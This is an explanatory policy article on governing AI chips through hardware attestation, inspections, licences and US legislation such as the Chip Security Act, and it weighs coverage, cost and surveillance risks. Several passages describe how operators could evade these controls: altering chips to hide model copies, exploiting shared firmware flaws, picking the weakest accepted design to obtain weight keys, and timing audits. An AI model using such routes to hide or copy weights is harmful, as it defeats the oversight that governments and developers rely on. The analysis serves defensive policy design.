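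Distrust of the chips would be strongest between rival governments. If one country's companies design the chips, a rival has reason to fear that they contain a backdoor. It may worry that the chips spy on it, or that they hide violations by the country that designed them while accurately reporting everyone else's.

Openly declared access has also met resistance. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which let government agencies listen to encrypted calls. O'Gara and colleagues recall that objections over privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use.

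Publishing the design would let outsiders look for hidden functions. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes NVIDIA's current GPU protection as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and its researchers had to reconstruct how the system fits together. Baker and colleagues call for open, thoroughly vetted designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, which chip makers would then have to adopt.

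The open part could be small. O'Gara and colleagues would publish only the governance mechanism and keep the rest of the chip secret to protect the maker's intellectual property. If a separate module only stores keys, encrypts and signs, researchers may also be able to prove mathematically that some kinds of attack can't succeed. The proof would cover only the module, so an attacker could still feed it false data from elsewhere on the chip.

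An open design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Someone has to scan the finished chip and compare its layout with the published plans, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. This is harder with modern chips, which have smaller structures and more layers in which to hide something. That complexity also makes it harder for an operator to find and alter a security feature.

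Even a perfect chip can't make up for a biased verifier. Sokolov compares attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder, which is credible because the crew neither builds it nor controls who reads it. NVIDIA's main method for validating GPU reports is its own remote service, so one company makes the chips, certifies their keys and judges their reports. A government that distrusts NVIDIA could run its own verifier, but it would still depend on NVIDIA's certificates. Separate verifiers for the developer and the licensee could expose a dishonest decision about a report, provided both used the same list of approved software.

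### Inspecting a sample of chips

Inspectors can open a random sample of servers, check the seals and compare the hardware with its specification. How much this achieves depends on how many altered chips the operator needs.

If an operator has altered 100 of its 10,000 chips to hide copies, 299 checks give a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip, as in the earlier example. But a single altered chip may be enough to steal the weights. 299 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take 9,500 checks. Sampling is therefore suitable for enforcing a limit on the number of copies, but it does little to protect the weights from theft.

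If the design itself has a hidden weakness that every chip shares, inspectors need to examine only one chip, as long as they know what to look for. If the manufacturer put the weakness only into one customer's chips, inspectors have to sample those. These calculations also assume that an inspector always recognises an altered chip, which O'Gara and colleagues doubt. They see a clear limit to how thorough on-site inspections can be, even with seals and video surveillance.

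O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of large-scale hardware alteration, in which assembly lines converted consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. They suggest that components could check one another's identities and not run in new combinations. This would hinder such conversions but also complicate ordinary repairs.

### Several independent checks

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, from security features in the chips to the monitors, staff reports and intelligence work described earlier. They do not expect any one technology to be sufficient, and they warn that operators will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially.

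The benefit of using several checks depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three checks each miss a hidden copy 20% of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if two of them rely on the same firmware and the operator has found a flaw in it, both fail and only the third can catch the copy, so the chance of a miss returns to 20%. A chip's workload certificates and its built-in meter could easily share such a flaw, though a power sensor from another manufacturer probably wouldn't.

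Similarly, O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving chips different versions of their key security parts, so that a successful attack works on only a fraction of them. They also note that operators replace AI chips every few years, which interrupts an attacker's work if the next generation fixes the old flaws. Replacement helps less against covert deployment, because older chips remain useful for it.

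Supporting different chip designs may even weaken a key service, because an attacker can choose the weakest accepted design to obtain the weights. Before releasing the key, the service must check for a sound TEE, a sealed enclosure, a guarded building and reports from both the processor and the AI chips, so that an attacker has to defeat all of these protections. For the highest security level, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also repeat RAND's recommendation that developers employ experts to search for unknown flaws in these components before an attacker finds them.

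## Coverage, cost and control of the scheme

Even hardware without these weaknesses limits only the copies that run on it. Data centres hold about 20 million AI chips, according to Satariano, Mozur and colleagues in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. NVIDIA already offers Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets owners prove where their chips are. It monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the total. A scheme that also counts copies would start with almost no chips covered.

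### How quickly coverage could spread

Gomes argues that a scheme can start with new chips and still succeed. Governments phased out leaded petrol and CFCs this way, holding new production to a stricter standard while tolerating old products for some years.

Suppose total computing capacity grows g-fold each year, the scheme covers every new chip, and nobody retires an old one. The uncovered share after t years is then:

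1 / gᵗ

The value of g depends on how computing capacity is measured. Epoch AI compared all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with the total a year earlier. Peak computing power had grown 2.6-fold and capacity for running AI agents 4.6-fold, according to a Russian-language news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The higher figure is more relevant here because covert deployment means running models. But it includes an unusually large jump between two generations of NVIDIA chips, and Epoch expects slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total will settle near the same rate.

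The table therefore uses 2.6. Its last two columns show what happens if a tenth of new capacity escapes the scheme.

| Years after the rule starts | Total capacity (start = 1) | Uncovered share if every new chip takes part | Uncovered share if a tenth of new capacity escapes | Uncovered capacity in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 38% | 45% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 15% | 23% | 1.6 |
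| 3 | 17.6 | 6% | 15% | 2.7 |

With g at 4.6 and no escapes, the uncovered share after three years would be only 1%.

### Why a falling share can mislead

The old chips can run as many copies as before, even as their share of total capacity shrinks. At eight chips per copy, 20 million chips can hold 2.5 million copies of the trillion-parameter model, and they could still do so three years later, when they would make up 6% of capacity. The true number is lower because many older chips have less memory than the example assumes, but it could rise if operators compress the model.

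The comparison with leaded petrol fails here because an old chip needs nothing more from its maker to run a hidden model, whereas old cars could no longer burn leaded petrol once filling stations stopped selling it. Only retirement takes an old chip out of use, which takes time. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts and keeps them in use for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. An owner may also sell a retired chip instead of scrapping it.

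A late start does more harm than the shares suggest. If the rule begins a year from now and then covers every new chip, it leaves 2.6 times today's capacity uncovered. A rule that begins today but misses a tenth of new capacity would take about three years to leave as much uncovered. Starting with an imperfect rule could therefore be better than waiting a long time for a perfect one, provided someone later closes the gaps.

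### Chips that would escape

NVIDIA supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the Stanford AI Index as reported in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. If only NVIDIA took part and other makers supplied 40% of new capacity, 43% of all capacity would still be uncovered after three years, and this uncovered capacity would be more than seven times today's total capacity.

The other makers are growing quickly. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI estimates equal 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's capacity. The research firm TrendForce reports that Amazon is also expanding production of its own chips and that Meta plans to speed up deployment of its designs in 2027 (Evertiq, *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026*, 2026). US law could require all of these companies to build in an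 attestation key, but it could not compel a Chinese maker such as Huawei to do so.

Smuggling involves far fewer chips. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025 before US authorities broke it up. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or at most 660 copies at eight chips per copy. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people over billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Each billion dollars would buy about 33,000 chips at the same price, enough for some 4,200 copies but less than 0.2% of the world's AI chips. A US senator's office counts at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

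The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had reached China. He maintained that NVIDIA had obeyed the law. If those chips had required operating licences, they would have stopped working when the licences ran out, whereas chips that only offer attestation would keep working.

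A foreign company can also rent chips in another country, where they stay at their registered address and pass every location check. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in this way, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Enforcing such a rule requires identifying the customer as well as the chip.

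These totals exclude consumer machines because Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips from five large designers. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. Gomes points to the Qwen3.5 models of February 2026, which came with compressed versions and official instructions for running them locally. Gomes also cites figures from an earlier Stanford report showing that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

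Part of that fall came from smaller models, so a threshold based on training computation will miss some abilities that once required a model above the threshold. Extending the scheme to laptops would close the gap but bring in hundreds of millions of owners. The case for controlling chips depends on advanced chips being few in number, so it would not apply to a scheme that included laptops.

### What US law would require

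The Chip Security Act is the US bill closest to such a scheme. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They had not yet released the final text or held the final votes, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

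The committee's version of the Chip Security Act is looser than the chip-tracking requirement that news reports often describe. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, under which the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad, within a year of enactment. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the customer's site also qualify, so a chip could comply without signing any reports. ZDNet Korea adds that the bill does not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch, and that it lets Commerce waive some of the rules.

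Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move chips back before an audit.

The bill would help to list and locate chips, but it doesn't cover what they run. It also applies only to chips outside the United States, which has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to Epoch figures that Gomes cites. If new chips go to the same places as old ones, full compliance would still leave most capacity uncovered.

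Eastland reports that one companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The other, the Match Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China.

### What the makers and China are doing

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which NVIDIA has not confirmed or put in writing.

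On 30 November NVIDIA announced that companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The requirement is evidence that location checks are practical on at least some current chips. The tool runs on Hopper and later generations but offers cryptographic attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has announced no penalty for companies that ignore it.

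A government that wanted attestation could make it a condition of export licences, since it has much less influence once the chips have left. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped at that point, and NVIDIA has since halted deliveries of the H200, its most advanced chip allowed for sale in China. At eight chips per copy of a model, 880,000 chips could hold 110,000 copies.

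China can use domestic chips instead of accepting such conditions. Its cloud companies are adopting them faster, and ByteDance is investing in its own designs, according to Evertiq. Huang argues that keeping NVIDIA out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. If he is right, a strict US rule could increase the number of chips that the rule does not cover.

Covering chips in both the United States and China would require an agreement between them. Gomes proposes a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Chips would send the body signed logs, and it would look more closely when those records didn't match declared work. A country that kept breaking the rules would lose access to shared computing. As with the nuclear agency, member governments would have to impose any export penalties themselves. Gomes also cites a proposal for the two countries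 to set up a first version by 2028.

### Who pays

Designing the hardware costs little per chip. Petrie and Aarne's upper estimate for a FlexHEG project was $100 million, or $5 a chip across 20 million chips. Sealed enclosures, inspectors and replacement parts would add to that.

Operators would probably pay more through lost output. In Asad and Grunseid's test on eight Blackwell chips, protected mode reduced output by about 3%. For an operator with 10,000 chips, that equals the work of 300 chips, or $9 million at $30,000 each. Honest customers also lose time. The new US rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. An executive at a company that sells NVIDIA servers in Malaysia told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance".

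Violators could cover part of the enforcement cost. The US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines resulting from their reports on chip smuggling, though the bill still needed a House vote. For poorer countries, Gomes suggests that development banks pay for the first governed chips in health, farming and education. Regional organisations such as the African Union would check the reports, giving countries without chip industries some control over the system they depend on.

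### Wider access in return for checks

The main benefit for buyers would be access to chips that governments might otherwise withhold. O'Gara and colleagues argue that a government that can see how exported chips are used has less reason to ban their sale, and that manufacturers then gain customers. They doubt that this would end controls on rival countries, because governments might require extremely high confidence. They think reliable location checks are more likely to allow continued sales to third countries that governments suspect of passing chips on.

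Malaysia is now in that position. The executive Martin interviewed said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. This is one seller's view, but it is the bargain O'Gara and colleagues describe.

Gomes makes a similar case for open-weight models. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs, and many others can get advanced AI only by renting it from abroad or downloading weights. If chips could enforce limits, developers and governments might have less reason to keep those weights closed. This benefit depends on how the authority uses its power, since an authority that can limit a public model to 100 copies can also refuse to approve any.

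### Surveillance and the off-switch

A registry of copies would show which organisations run which models, where and on how many chips. Gomes cites a warning by Vipra that governments could use hardware controls to monitor and shut down computing they find inconvenient. Companies also have reason to worry, because the records would reveal their capacity to competitors. Fleet Intelligence already sends data about customers' machines to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs.

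Gomes proposes a public, tamper-evident log of every licence, check and penalty, with independent audits. Civil society groups would have seats on the oversight body and the right to challenge its decisions. The log would make abuse harder to hide, but people would learn of it only afterwards. Readable entries would expose the operators' business, but if the entries are encrypted, the public has to trust the auditors who can read them. The log also would not show what an official did with a copy of the data outside the system.

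Gomes, citing Heim, notes that a foreign government's power to disable chips may deter even its allies from buying them. The proposed safeguard is to require signatures from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons require more than one authorised person to activate them. FlexHEG also uses this safeguard for changes to its rules. Requiring several signatures works well for new restrictions because no government can impose one alone.

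It works less well for licence renewals. If k of n parties must sign a renewal, n − k + 1 of them can block it by doing nothing:

| Signatures needed from five governments | Refusals that stop renewal |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures lets any one government shut down the chips by refusing to sign, even though the rule looks safest against abuse. A sensible design would require many signatures to restrict chips and few to renew licences, but two friendly governments could then keep licensing an operator that the other three had caught cheating.

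Offline licences reduce the threat. An owner with a 90-day licence has up to 90 days to negotiate or find other hardware, but still depends on the issuer afterwards. Both safeguards assume that the manufacturer can't bypass the signatures. If the manufacturer can sign new firmware alone, its home government may be able to order it to do so.

### Favoured firms and new uses

Whoever grants licences can favour some companies over others. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether NVIDIA holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family had influenced his decisions. The opening of an inquiry does not establish that they did, but it shows how one official's interests can cast doubt on a whole licensing system. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip companies could also use these mechanisms to enforce their own terms of sale, for example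 by stopping customers from using cheaper gaming chips in data centres.

Open standards would let any manufacturer build compatible chips and any country run its own verifier. Gomes would still let companies patent their versions for a limited time, during which rivals might have to pay them. Even with a shared report format, an authority would have to decide whose chips count as genuine, and it could keep a new manufacturer out by leaving its certificate off the approved list.

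The scheme could also spread to purposes that nobody agreed to at the start. Gomes expects to add to the three starting rules once governments trust the system, and Asianet Newsable reports that the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department study further safeguards. The proposed protection is an expiry date on each mandate, after which lawmakers would have to renew it. They may do so without much debate if the renewal is part of a large bill that always passes.

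Expiring licences also cause a problem if the law itself has an expiry date. The restrictions should end when the law lapses, but chips that need a licence will stop working if the authority that issues them no longer exists. The designers would have to prepare for this before selling the chips, for instance by having several parties hold a permanent licence that they release when the mandate ends. Anyone who obtained that licence early could remove the restrictions on every chip it covers.
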